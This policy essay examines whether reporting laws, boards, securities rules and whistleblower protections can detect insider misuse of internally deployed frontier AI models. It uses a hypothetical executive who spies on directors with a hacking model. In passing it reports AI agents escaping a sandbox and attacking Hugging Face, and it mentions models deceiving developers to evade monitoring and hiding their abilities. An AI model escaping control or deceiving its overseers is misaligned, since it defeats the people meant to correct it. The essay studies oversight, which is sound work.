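Filing a report confidentially keeps it from competitors and makes it harder to steal, but it also gives a small group of officials information that nobody else outside the company has, an advantage that grows with the report's secrecy.

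A head of state who learned through compulsory disclosure that a company had the best hacking model could order the company to reserve it for the security services and tell nobody else about it. The company might have few ways to refuse, and legislators who had never heard of the model would not know to object. The disclosure law would then have moved exclusive access from an executive to a government that also controls an army and a police force.

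A government can use disclosures to favour itself even if it has no access to the model. Officials could prepare their own defences and leave the opposition's computers exposed, or pass research plans to a friendlier company. They could also threaten to publish a company's secrets unless it cooperated. The Oregon law in *Stolfi* lets the state publish trade secrets when it judges this to be in the public interest, although the state had not published any, according to the legal blog Inverse Condemnation. The Ninth Circuit rejected the manufacturers' claim that the law took their property. A government needs some such power for emergencies, but dishonest officials could use it to extract favours.

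Even without a reporting duty, a government could learn of a powerful model through spies, contracts or the company's own announcements. A government with no bad intentions may also want fewer people to have access, as when the White House opposed expanding Glasswing. A reporting duty would still make a difference, because it would give the government accurate details early and regularly.

The natural reply is to send the report to several recipients in different branches and parties, as Davidson and colleagues propose. Other recipients cannot physically stop a government from taking a model, but they make it harder to do so in secret. They also increase the risk of leaks. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking a report in a given year and a 20% chance of siding with a government that wants to abuse it. With four independent recipients instead of one, the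 chance of a leak rises to about 8%, but the chance that all of them side with the government falls to 0.16%.

Here too, recipients who follow the same person's lead count as one. If three of the four are agencies that always side with the same president, the chance that nobody objects rises to 4%, while the chance of a leak is still about 8%. Adding a second agency under the same president creates another target for theft and provides almost no extra protection, whereas adding an opposition legislator provides a good deal of protection for the same risk.

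The recipients also don't all need the same report. California's SB 53 already requires companies to send the state confidential summaries about the risks of internal use, and a legislature could build on that by adjusting the detail for each recipient. A technical agency might need to know how the monitoring works and how the company trained the model. Legislators from each party might need only two pages on what the model can do that public models cannot, how many people can use it, and what share of the computing power each user takes. These facts are the most likely to expose misuse by executives or officials, and they would be of little use to a thief or competitor.

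## Do current laws bring the relevant facts to regulators in time?

No law yet requires a company to send legislators a two-page account of who uses its best model. Laws in California and New York come closest. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European Union's AI Act may also cover internal use, but this is unsettled. A bill before the US Senate would let the federal government demand far more than the state laws do.

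The United States had a national reporting rule for a little over a year. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies training the largest models to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their security for model weights, and their safety test results. The duty began with training, so it could have covered models that companies never released. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

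Kwon and Casper compared the two state laws, the EU rules and the Senate bill as they stood in January 2026, and found three gaps. It is often unclear whether a rule covers internal use. Companies assess their models at fixed points, although internal models can change every day. And regulators have no independent way to learn which internal models exist. They trace all three gaps to product-safety law, which assumes that the danger starts when a product reaches customers.

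### What each regime requires

| Regime | Information about internal use | Recipient | Timing | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments; serious incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets; incidents within 15 days | Exempt from public records law; only staff who need to know |
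| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Summaries of risk assessments; serious incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Summaries every three months, or on another schedule that the office accepts; incidents within 72 hours | Exempt from public records law; the office may share summaries with other agencies |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (if they apply) | The company's general safety framework; serious incidents; possibly a detailed Model Report | The European Commission's AI Office | Model Report when a model goes on the market, then updates after material changes | Officials must protect trade secrets |
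| Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (a bill) | Code, training data, weights and technical details | Secretary of Energy | On request | Classified testing |

The two state laws define their terms almost identically (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, a public copy of the Californian act; New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). Both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting the original training run and any later retraining. An executive's retrained private copy of a frontier model is therefore legally a frontier model too.

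Most of the duties on internal use apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including the risk from internal use, and how they protect unreleased weights from outsiders and their own staff.

The revenue threshold can exempt a company from giving summaries of internal risk to either state, however capable its models are. Safe Superintelligence, for instance, could have the best model in the world and almost no revenue. It would then be exempt unless a bigger company controlled it, although it would still have to report serious incidents.

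### Whether a bid for power counts as a catastrophic risk

What a company must tell California depends heavily on the law's definition of catastrophic risk. This is "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

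- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

The executive who reads the directors' messages and leaks a minister's letters does not kill anyone. The property threshold is a little easier to reach, because the law counts intangible property and a competitor's stolen research might be worth more than $1 billion. But the executive told the model what to steal and read what it brought back, which is human supervision. Because the model also never escaped its user's control, the scheme falls outside the definition, however large the thefts are.

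A lawyer could contest this in some cases. An executive who leaves a thousand copies of a model running overnight may not be meaningfully supervising them, and a model with a secret loyalty to the chief executive arguably evades its developer's control. In either case, the definition would still require the deaths or the billion dollars in damage. A violent coup using autonomous weapons could meet it, but a bloodless one almost certainly would not.

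As a result, the more closely a person directs a crime, the less likely it is to count, unless it involves one of the listed weapons. This is sensible in a law about AI systems that act on their own, but it leaves out most of what a power-seeking insider would do. The definition also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". A president who reserved a company's best model for political work would presumably call that lawful, and the company might then leave the risk out of its assessment.

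New York uses the same definition and the same exclusion. The U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, comes closer to covering the problem. Its list of adverse incidents includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". That could describe an insider's bid for power, although the "and" might mean that an incident must erode all three.

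### What a Californian summary can leave out

Under SB 53, a large developer must send a "summary of any assessment" of the catastrophic risk from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services. Because of the word "any", a company that carried out no assessment in a given quarter has nothing to summarise. It can't avoid assessments forever, because it must publish its approach to internal risk and then follow it. But the law sets no minimum number of assessments and no standard for how thorough they should be.

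A company's summary does not have to include test results, methods or logs. The company also does not have to list its internal models, say what staff use them for, or report how many people have access to them, even though these facts are the most likely to expose an insider.

The summary might still expose the executive indirectly. A company that honestly assessed the flaw-finding model would have to consider whether the model could launch a cyberattack without supervision, so the summary might mention that it breaks into networks. This would contradict the executive's story to the board about the coding assistant, but the officials reading the summary wouldn't know about that story, and the directors might never see the summary.

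A company's framework must describe how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally". Neither state defines "extensively", which troubles Kwon and Casper because they see the word as the boundary between ordinary development and regulated internal use. Its role is narrower than that, since the duty to send summaries refers to internal use of any extent, but the vagueness still matters for the review. If "extensively" means use by many people, a model used only by the chief executive and four colleagues would not count as extensively used, however much work they gave it.

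The developer can also replace the three-month interval with "another reasonable schedule" by notifying the office in writing, and it doesn't need the office's approval. It could probably defend a six-month schedule, but whether it could defend an annual one depends on what a court thinks is reasonable.

Earlier drafts of the bill would have made more of this public. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (11 September 2025), amendments removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements and substituted confidential summaries. The committee lists this among changes meant to address opponents' concerns, along with dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million, and removing contractors from the whistleblower protections. Governor Gavin Newsom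 signed the bill on 29 September.

Making the assessments confidential was reasonable, since a thief or a competitor could exploit the information in them. Dropping the audits did more damage, because journalists and researchers who might have noticed a false claim can't see confidential filings, and auditors could have done some of that checking.

The Office of Emergency Services must restrict the summaries of internal risk to staff with "a specific need to know", and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The office and the attorney general are allowed to pass reports of serious incidents, and reports from employees, to the legislature, the governor and federal agencies. The clause allowing this does not mention the summaries, so it is doubtful whether the office could show one to a legislator. The office's annual report to the legislature, due from January 2027,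 will cover only incidents, in anonymous and aggregated form.

California already accepts summaries and incident reports through an online portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Confidentiality rules prevent outsiders from judging how detailed or useful companies' filings are.

### New York's changes

New York copied most of this and improved some of it. A company that wants a different reporting schedule needs the agreement of the new office in the Department of Financial Services. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) lets that office share the summaries with other government bodies and requires it to consider sending them to the attorney general. Other agencies could therefore see a worrying summary, but only if the office chose to share it.

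From 2028 the office will also send an annual report to the governor and to legislative leaders, including the minority leaders of both houses, so an opposition party will be entitled to some information. The report must contain anonymous figures on incidents and any information that the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. A yearly report without company names would be of little use to a legislator trying to stop a plot, but it could show, for example, that several companies now restrict their best model to a handful of people.

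The New York office can also make rules, which might let it define "extensively". California's legislature struck out a similar power that would have let its attorney general adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the main definitions each year, which will take effect only if the legislature passes them.

New York's act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, which could exclude some internal models. A released model will nearly always qualify because companies sell public models everywhere. The act would not cover a secret model running on machines in Texas for five people in San Francisco.

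### Whether the EU Act covers internal models

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out arguments for and against the Act covering AI systems that companies deploy internally, and calls the question open. The case for coverage begins with the Act's definition of putting an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use". On that reading, a company that starts using a new system in its own European offices has put it into service.

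The Act treats an AI system separately from the general-purpose model inside it. Its rules for general-purpose models, including the strictest ones for the most capable, apply when a company places a model on the market, but the Act does not say that using a model internally counts as doing so. Those who argue that internal models are covered rely on Recital 97, in the Act's introductory text, which says that a model should count as placed on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think most internal models would be covered this way, because they usually need tools, permissions and connections to company computers before they can do real work.

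Opponents can point to two research exemptions. The first covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Supporters reply that it stops applying once staff use the system for real work. The second covers systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think it would protect, for example, a model that a company builds to study deception, but not one that speeds up work on the company's next product.

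Recital 97 poses a further difficulty for supporters because it also says that the duties on models should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and if that use does not affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a commercial product would probably fail the first condition and remain covered. The executive's private adviser might meet it, but reading the directors' messages plainly affects their rights, so the exemption should not protect the executive's scheme. This is a better result than California's definition gives, though it depends on a recital, which can guide a court but can't create a duty by itself.

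If internal-only models were covered, the voluntary Code of Practice, which the EU approved in July 2025, would apply to companies that sign it. Signatories must assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and produce Model Reports with detailed test results and descriptions of capabilities. These reports would be much more useful than a Californian summary. But Kwon and Casper say that regulators would not normally get them for internal-only models, because the Code requires them only when a model goes on the market. Regulators would mostly see the company's framework, a high-level description of its procedures.

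This fits awkwardly with the argument from Recital 97. If internal use of a system means its model counts as placed on the market, a Model Report should be due as well. Otherwise, the model may fall outside the rules altogether. Until a court or the AI Office settles the matter, a cautious company would file the report, but one that wanted secrecy could plausibly argue that it didn't have to.

Even under the broad reading, the law covers only use within the EU. A Californian company could therefore keep its newest model outside the law by using it only at head office and giving its engineers in Dublin an older one.

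### Learning that a model exists

The Senate bill would give officials the most detailed information of the four regimes. The Secretary of Energy could ask a developer for a model's weights, code and training data, and the department would run classified tests on the model. The bill covers companies once they take steps to start a large training run. But it defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying a model without cooperating would not affect a model used only internally.

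Kwon and Casper conclude that the bill can't be enforced against a company that keeps its systems internal. The bill is somewhat stronger than that, because its fine of at least $1 million a day also applies to a developer that withholds what the Secretary requests. Their better objection is that the Secretary can't request the weights of a model without knowing the model exists, and officials get few clues about a model with no customers.

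The Department of Energy could easily list the main frontier developers but would find it harder to learn about individual models. It might partly solve this with a standing request that each company report every new model above the training threshold, since the bill covers any information "necessary to carry out the program". Writing that reporting duty into the bill would be safer. A register of companies achieves little without one. Under New York's act, for example, large developers must file a statement every two years giving their names, addresses, major owners and contact people, but they don't have to name any of their models.

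The bill's prospects are poor. Its sponsors, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, were pressing for a vote in September 2026, a year after introducing it. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the Speaker of the House had signalled no action before the November elections, and that President Trump had called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Under a competing bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), licensed outside organisations would assess the largest developers' frameworks, governance and risk monitoring, which is closer to inspection than to reporting.

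Officials can also learn about a model when something goes wrong, but the states define a critical safety incident narrowly. Stealing or tampering with a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If an insider stole a company's best model, the company would not have to report it under this heading until somebody was hurt. An incident in which a model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, so parts of the Hugging Face affair might qualify. The executive's break-ins would not, because the model was following instructions.

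The EU Code is better here because signatories have to report serious cybersecurity breaches even if they never release the model involved. If the model is within the Act's scope, the AI Office should therefore learn of a theft of weights before anyone misuses them.

Regulators' remaining source of information is the company's staff. SB 53 protects employees who report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It probably doesn't cover the engineer who retrained the private copy or the person who allocated the machines.

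They would have some protection under California's general whistleblower law, which covers employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of law. Breaking into the directors' messages is likely to be a crime regardless of SB 53. An engineer who knew only that five executives had a powerful model to themselves would have a weaker claim to protection, because that isn't illegal. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

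### Release, the calendar or a change in risk

Besides the confidential summaries, both states require a public transparency report when a company deploys a new frontier model. They define deployment as making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. Release is a convenient time for a report because companies already test their models and write system cards then.

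Staff are also busiest just before a release. If a missing report can delay a launch, they will finish it on time whether or not it is any good, and safety researchers will put aside more useful work to help. A release deadline also encourages people to think of a model as harmless until it goes on sale, although staff may have been using it for months and someone could have stolen it at any time since training. If the company never releases the model, the report is never due. A company might also delay a release to avoid the paperwork, which would prolong insiders' exclusive access.

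Calendar deadlines avoid most of these problems. No launch depends on them, and they can cover both released and unreleased models. But reports go out of date. Relying on last quarter's report means treating test results from an older model as evidence about a newer one. This is reasonable while progress is gradual and the company's safeguards would still work for a model somewhat more capable than the one it tested.

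The earlier formula for algorithmic efficiency can be used to estimate how quickly a report becomes outdated. At the ordinary pace, with k = 3, efficiency improves by about 31% in 90 days (3^(90/365) ≈ 1.31). If AI research assistants raise k to 9, it improves by about 72%. A safety margin that was sufficient at the first rate might be too small at the second, so faster progress calls for more frequent reports.

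The alternative is to require a report when the risk changes. Under the IAPS guide to risk reporting, a company would write one whenever it put a substantially more capable or riskier model into internal use. The EU Code has a similar rule for updating Model Reports, and its examples of changes that trigger an update include giving a model new tools or more computing power. This approach comes closest to what a regulator needs, but the company decides which changes are big enough to require a report.

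Many small changes can add up without any of them triggering a report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company must report any model that is more than 5% better than the previous version, and that retraining makes an internal model 1% better every working day. After 60 working days the model is about 82% better (1.01⁶⁰ ≈ 1.82), and the company has reported nothing. The rule would work much better if companies had to compare each model with the last version they reported.

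It can also be hard to say when internal use began. A few researchers try out a new model, other teams start using it, and eventually the company depends on it without anyone having decided to deploy it. Requiring a report before the first use would bring back the rush of a release deadline, and would do so more often, because companies try out many more models than they sell. Companies would also resist publishing details of models they have not yet announced.

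A narrower rule could avoid some of this. It might require a company to include in its next quarterly report any model that is well ahead of its public ones and that staff have used for more than, say, 30 days. Kwon and Casper suggest another threshold, based on the total computing power a company has used to run a model. This is easier to verify than a judgement about risk, though it may catch some harmless models and miss dangerous ones. It is particularly useful against insider misuse, since an executive running ten thousand copies of a model would soon cross the threshold, though one who only asked it for advice twice a day might never do so.

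### Six weeks with Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview illustrates how much these choices matter. Anthropic's staff had the model for at least six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April 2026. Giving it to outside partners that day was probably a deployment under SB 53, since they were using it to find flaws in their own software and not mainly to evaluate it. The law therefore required a transparency report only when purely internal use ended.

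The quarterly summary could have come sooner, depending on the dates. If a 42-day period starts at a random point in a 90-day reporting cycle, the chance that a report falls due within it is 42/90, or about 47%. When a report does fall due, an average of 21 days remain. Including the cases in which no report falls due, the regulator would have the information for an average of about 10 of the 42 days.

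| Reporting rule | Chance of a report within the 42 days | Average days of warning before the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| On release | 0% | 0 |
| Every 180 days | 23% | 5 |
| Every 90 days | 47% | 10 |
| Every 30 days | 100% | 27 |
| 14 days after internal use begins | 100% | 28 |

These figures assume that each report covers everything up to the day it is due. If a company needs two weeks to assess a model and write the summary, models that came into use in the two weeks before a deadline would not appear until the next report. The chance under a 90-day cycle then falls to 28/90, or 31%.

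If internal use of Mythos Preview began on 24 February and the company filed its quarterly summary at the end of March, the state would have received it a week before the announcement. Longer periods of internal use are easier to catch. OpenAI worked with GPT-4 internally for six months, long enough for two quarterly reports, and a model that a company never releases will eventually appear in one. Quarterly reporting is weakest when a company has exclusive use of a model for a short period, which could still be long enough to read a board's messages or copy a competitor's research.

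An executive who knows the schedule could also start the day after a report goes in, rather than at random, and have almost 90 days before the next one, or longer if the company had chosen a longer interval. Unscheduled requests would make this harder. If a regulator asked for an up-to-date account at unpredictable times, on average once every 90 days, the chance of a request in any given 42-day period would be about 37% (1 − e^(−42/90)). That is lower than the 47% for a fixed schedule and a random start, but the executive could not reduce it to zero by choosing when to start. The Senate bill's power to demand information would allow such requests, and a state could make them in addition to requiring quarterly summaries.

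## Can boards and regulators act on what they learn?

Suppose the next quarterly report does mention the executive's flaw-finding model, and a director and a California official both read it in time. Directors have a lot of power, and this one can call a vote to dismiss the executive, but they get most of their information from the people they supervise. State officials don't answer to the executive. They can refer the matter to the attorney general, who may sue for a fine, but they have few ways to stop a company from using a model.

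### What a board can do

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so their directors can remove a chief executive and inspect any company records they need for their work. But directors are part-time and mostly read papers that management has prepared, and they won't ask for the logs of a model they have never heard of.

Delaware's courts have given boards some reason to ask about major risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after a listeria outbreak killed three people. Managers had received worrying test results for years, but according to the complaint, the board had no regular process for hearing about food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because directors must at least try to set up a way of learning about the risks most central to the business.

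Directors of an AI company who never asked for a list of internal models might face a similar claim. Shareholders would have to show bad faith, which is difficult. A report makes it easier, because a director who has read that five people are using a model that can break into networks can't later plead ignorance.

### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board used its strongest power on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Within five days, Altman was returning as chief executive and three of the four directors were leaving the board.

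One of them, Helen Toner, explained the decision on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She said Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had sometimes lied to it. According to Toner, the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said Altman had given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes on several occasions, so they could hardly judge how well those processes worked.

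According to Keach Hagey's 2025 account in the Wall Street Journal, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three changes to the unreleased GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one. Microsoft had meanwhile started testing GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. The independent directors learned of the test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting where nobody had mentioned it.

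Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and another of the four, testified in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He said that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, and that he had sent it as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. But Sutskever conceded that some of the claims were second-hand and that an inexperienced board had rushed the process.

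Altman's defenders dispute both the facts and their importance. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, wrote in The Economist in 2024 that ChatGPT had launched as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion after a breakdown of trust, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal.

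Even by WilmerHale's account, the directors no longer trusted their main source of information. Their only real alternative was the testimony of other executives, which they could not easily publish or check. A regular report on internal models, backed by usage records, would have given them stronger evidence to show employees and investors. It might not have changed the outcome, since the staff also had large shareholdings to protect. But employees might forgive a chief executive for being evasive and not for reading the directors' private messages.

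### Review before staff use

A company can also stop a model before insiders start using it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a process in which a model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. A review before staff use is much better timed than a rule that applies only at release, because the executive would need approval before using the model for real work.

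The reviewers would also have to consider whether people inside the company could misuse the model. OpenAI's plan for the internal stage centres on testing the model's alignment and monitoring its behaviour, while protection against misuse begins at release. A model that obeys an executive's harmful orders could easily pass an alignment test.

For at least one earlier model, OpenAI relied partly on its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own staff. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for handling severe risks, the group makes recommendations and management decides, with a board committee overseeing both. If the same group reviews models before staff use them, management could overrule it or influence who sits on it. Whether OpenAI has kept the staff behind such reviews is also disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI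 had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI replied that the team remained.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the board committee could halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds allowed it. It is less clear from that wording whether the committee could also stop the chief executive from using a model.

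The committee can judge more if it sees the reasoning behind an approval. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training where a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration. A director could usefully ask for one more page in this documentation, listing the people who would get access and what they could do without anyone else's approval.

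### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, which made investors another audience for what it says about its internal AI use. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), the company reported in its October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September. The amount of code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

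The company had published similar figures before, but a false statement in a securities filing carries much more legal risk for the people who make it. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the document that registers shares for sale, and the company can be liable even if the mistake was innocent. Directors can also be personally liable unless they show that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement. An outside director therefore has a financial reason to check what the chief executive says.

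The duty continues after the listing, when the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify each quarterly and annual report. Wilfully certifying a false report can bring up to 20 years in prison. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator that enforces these rules, can subpoena documents and witnesses.

Securities law exists to protect investors, who mostly want to know about profits and risks to profits. A listed company has no general duty to reveal everything important. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors could not use the main anti-fraud rule to sue over pure silence, although they could sue over half-truths. If Anthropic said its staff used internal models only for research when an executive was using one to spy on the board, that would be a half-truth. If it never mentioned the model, it might not be breaking this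 rule.

An obscure rule on executive perks might lead to more disclosure. Listed companies have to disclose the perks they give top executives, such as personal flights on the company jet, once these exceed $10,000 a year in total. An executive's private use of a model could pass that figure in a day or two at the rates that OpenAI's heaviest users reach. However, the company would not have to count use directly related to the executive's job, so an executive would presumably describe private use as strategy work.

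### Fines under SB 53

California's Office of Emergency Services receives companies' reports on internal use, but SB 53 doesn't give it or anyone else the power to order a company to stop using a model. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to file a required document, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own published framework.

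New York will fine companies up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In both states, a company does not necessarily break the law if it truthfully reports an alarming use of a model, follows its own framework and carries on.

The first public test of California's penalties concerned a released model, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI released the coding model in February 2026 and rated its cybersecurity risk as "high" under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by skipping safeguards that the framework requires at that level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

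OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of autonomy, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

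OpenAI wrote both the rule and the explanation of what it meant. A company could give itself more room in its next framework by wording its safeguards more vaguely. The Midas Project could complain only because it had two public documents to compare, the framework and the safety report released with the model. If OpenAI had kept GPT-5.3-Codex for its own staff, outsiders would have had no safety report to read.

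### California's suit against OpenAI

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but California didn't learn of the attack through SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the attack fell short of the law's harm threshold and occurred in a kind of safety evaluation that the law excludes. Whether the exclusion applies is debatable, because it covers evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI's exercise tested hacking. Even without the exclusion, the deception would have been reportable only if it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

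California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation. The state served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). It sued on 16 November.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. The first bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public its experiments were under strict control when it had missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping. The second covers conduct that endangers or obstructs the public at large. The state argues that anyone with an internet-connected computer has to bear the risk of OpenAI's experiments.

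The state wants a court to make OpenAI pay civil penalties, change its practices, and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to KSL's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are at most $2,500 per violation, far below SB 53's maximum, but a court can find many violations if a company misled many people. An order to change OpenAI's practices could matter more than the penalties. Nuisance law doesn't depend on whether OpenAI sold the model, so a judge could restrict how the company tests models it never releases.

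SB 53 reports seem to have played no part in the complaint. Its caption does not cite the law, and its opening pages attribute the state's information to public reporting, OpenAI's own statements and the investigation. During the investigation, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing.

Even with a subpoena, the state got less than it wanted. In its complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of answering with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. KSL reported that Pusateri also said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports on the attack, strengthened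 its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. A court has not yet decided who is right.

The attack was unusually easy to discover because Hugging Face noticed it and, by OpenAI's account, told OpenAI. The state still took 118 days after OpenAI's public announcement to sue, and any court order will take longer. If an executive secretly used a model against the board, no outside victim would be likely to raise the alarm, and the executive could finish well within that time.

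If officials did learn of the executive's scheme, they wouldn't need an AI law to act. Breaking into the directors' messages is a crime, and prosecutors can get search warrants and seize computers in days. Existing criminal law is a stronger response than SB 53 to the worst parts of the scheme, if somebody gives the police evidence. It is of little use against an executive who keeps an AI that gives brilliant strategic advice from everyone else and asks it only lawful questions.

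### Power to block a model

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by requiring developers to undergo annual outside audits and maintain a way to shut down their models. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI opposed the bill but has since asked the state to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

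A federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress would let the government block a model. Officials would first have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Politico published the bill's text on 16 October 2026. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

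Requiring a court's approval is a sensible precaution against a government that wants to control a powerful model for its own ends. But a test of imminent danger suits a model that is about to help someone release a pathogen much better than one that is slowly giving five people an advantage over everyone else. By the time the second danger looked imminent, those five people might have too much influence for a court order to stop them.

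The government would also need good evidence quickly, and most of it would be inside the company. A quarterly summary of a model's ability to break into networks would show that it could cause harm, but not that harm was close. The bill would also override some state laws. If these included the duty to report on internal use, officials could lose a source of information. Anthropic said that the wording of the override was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

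### Whistleblowers

If the official reports are false or too vague, a board or regulator may still hear the truth from an employee, as OpenAI's directors did in a hallway conversation. California's SB 53 protects only certain safety staff who blow the whistle, and other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

SB 53 also gives those safety staff a route to the board. A large developer must share concerns from its anonymous channel with its officers and directors at least every quarter, but it need not share a complaint with an officer or director accused in it. If whoever runs the channel at the company does so honestly, the directors could learn about the executive's scheme without the executive seeing the complaint first.

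Anthropic's listing widens the legal protection for its staff. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees and contractors of listed companies, whatever their job, if they report what they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders. The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. An Anthropic engineer who knew that a filing misdescribed an internal model would have legal protection and a possible reward, and the reward might make up for a lost career.

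Employees would first have to realise that something was wrong. In the executive's scheme, the engineer who retrained the private copy may believe it is for research. The person who allocates the machines sees a large job labelled "strategy". A security engineer notices that one group's sessions leave no logs and assumes a lawyer asked for this. None of them has seen a crime, and an employee who reports an odd computing job may only annoy a powerful boss.

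Reports can help employees connect what each of them knows, if they are allowed to read the reports. Suppose a report says the company has no copies of its best model without safeguards. An engineer who made one last month would know that the report is false. This is a good reason to share at least a summary with employees, as Stix and colleagues propose, even if the report also goes to a regulator.

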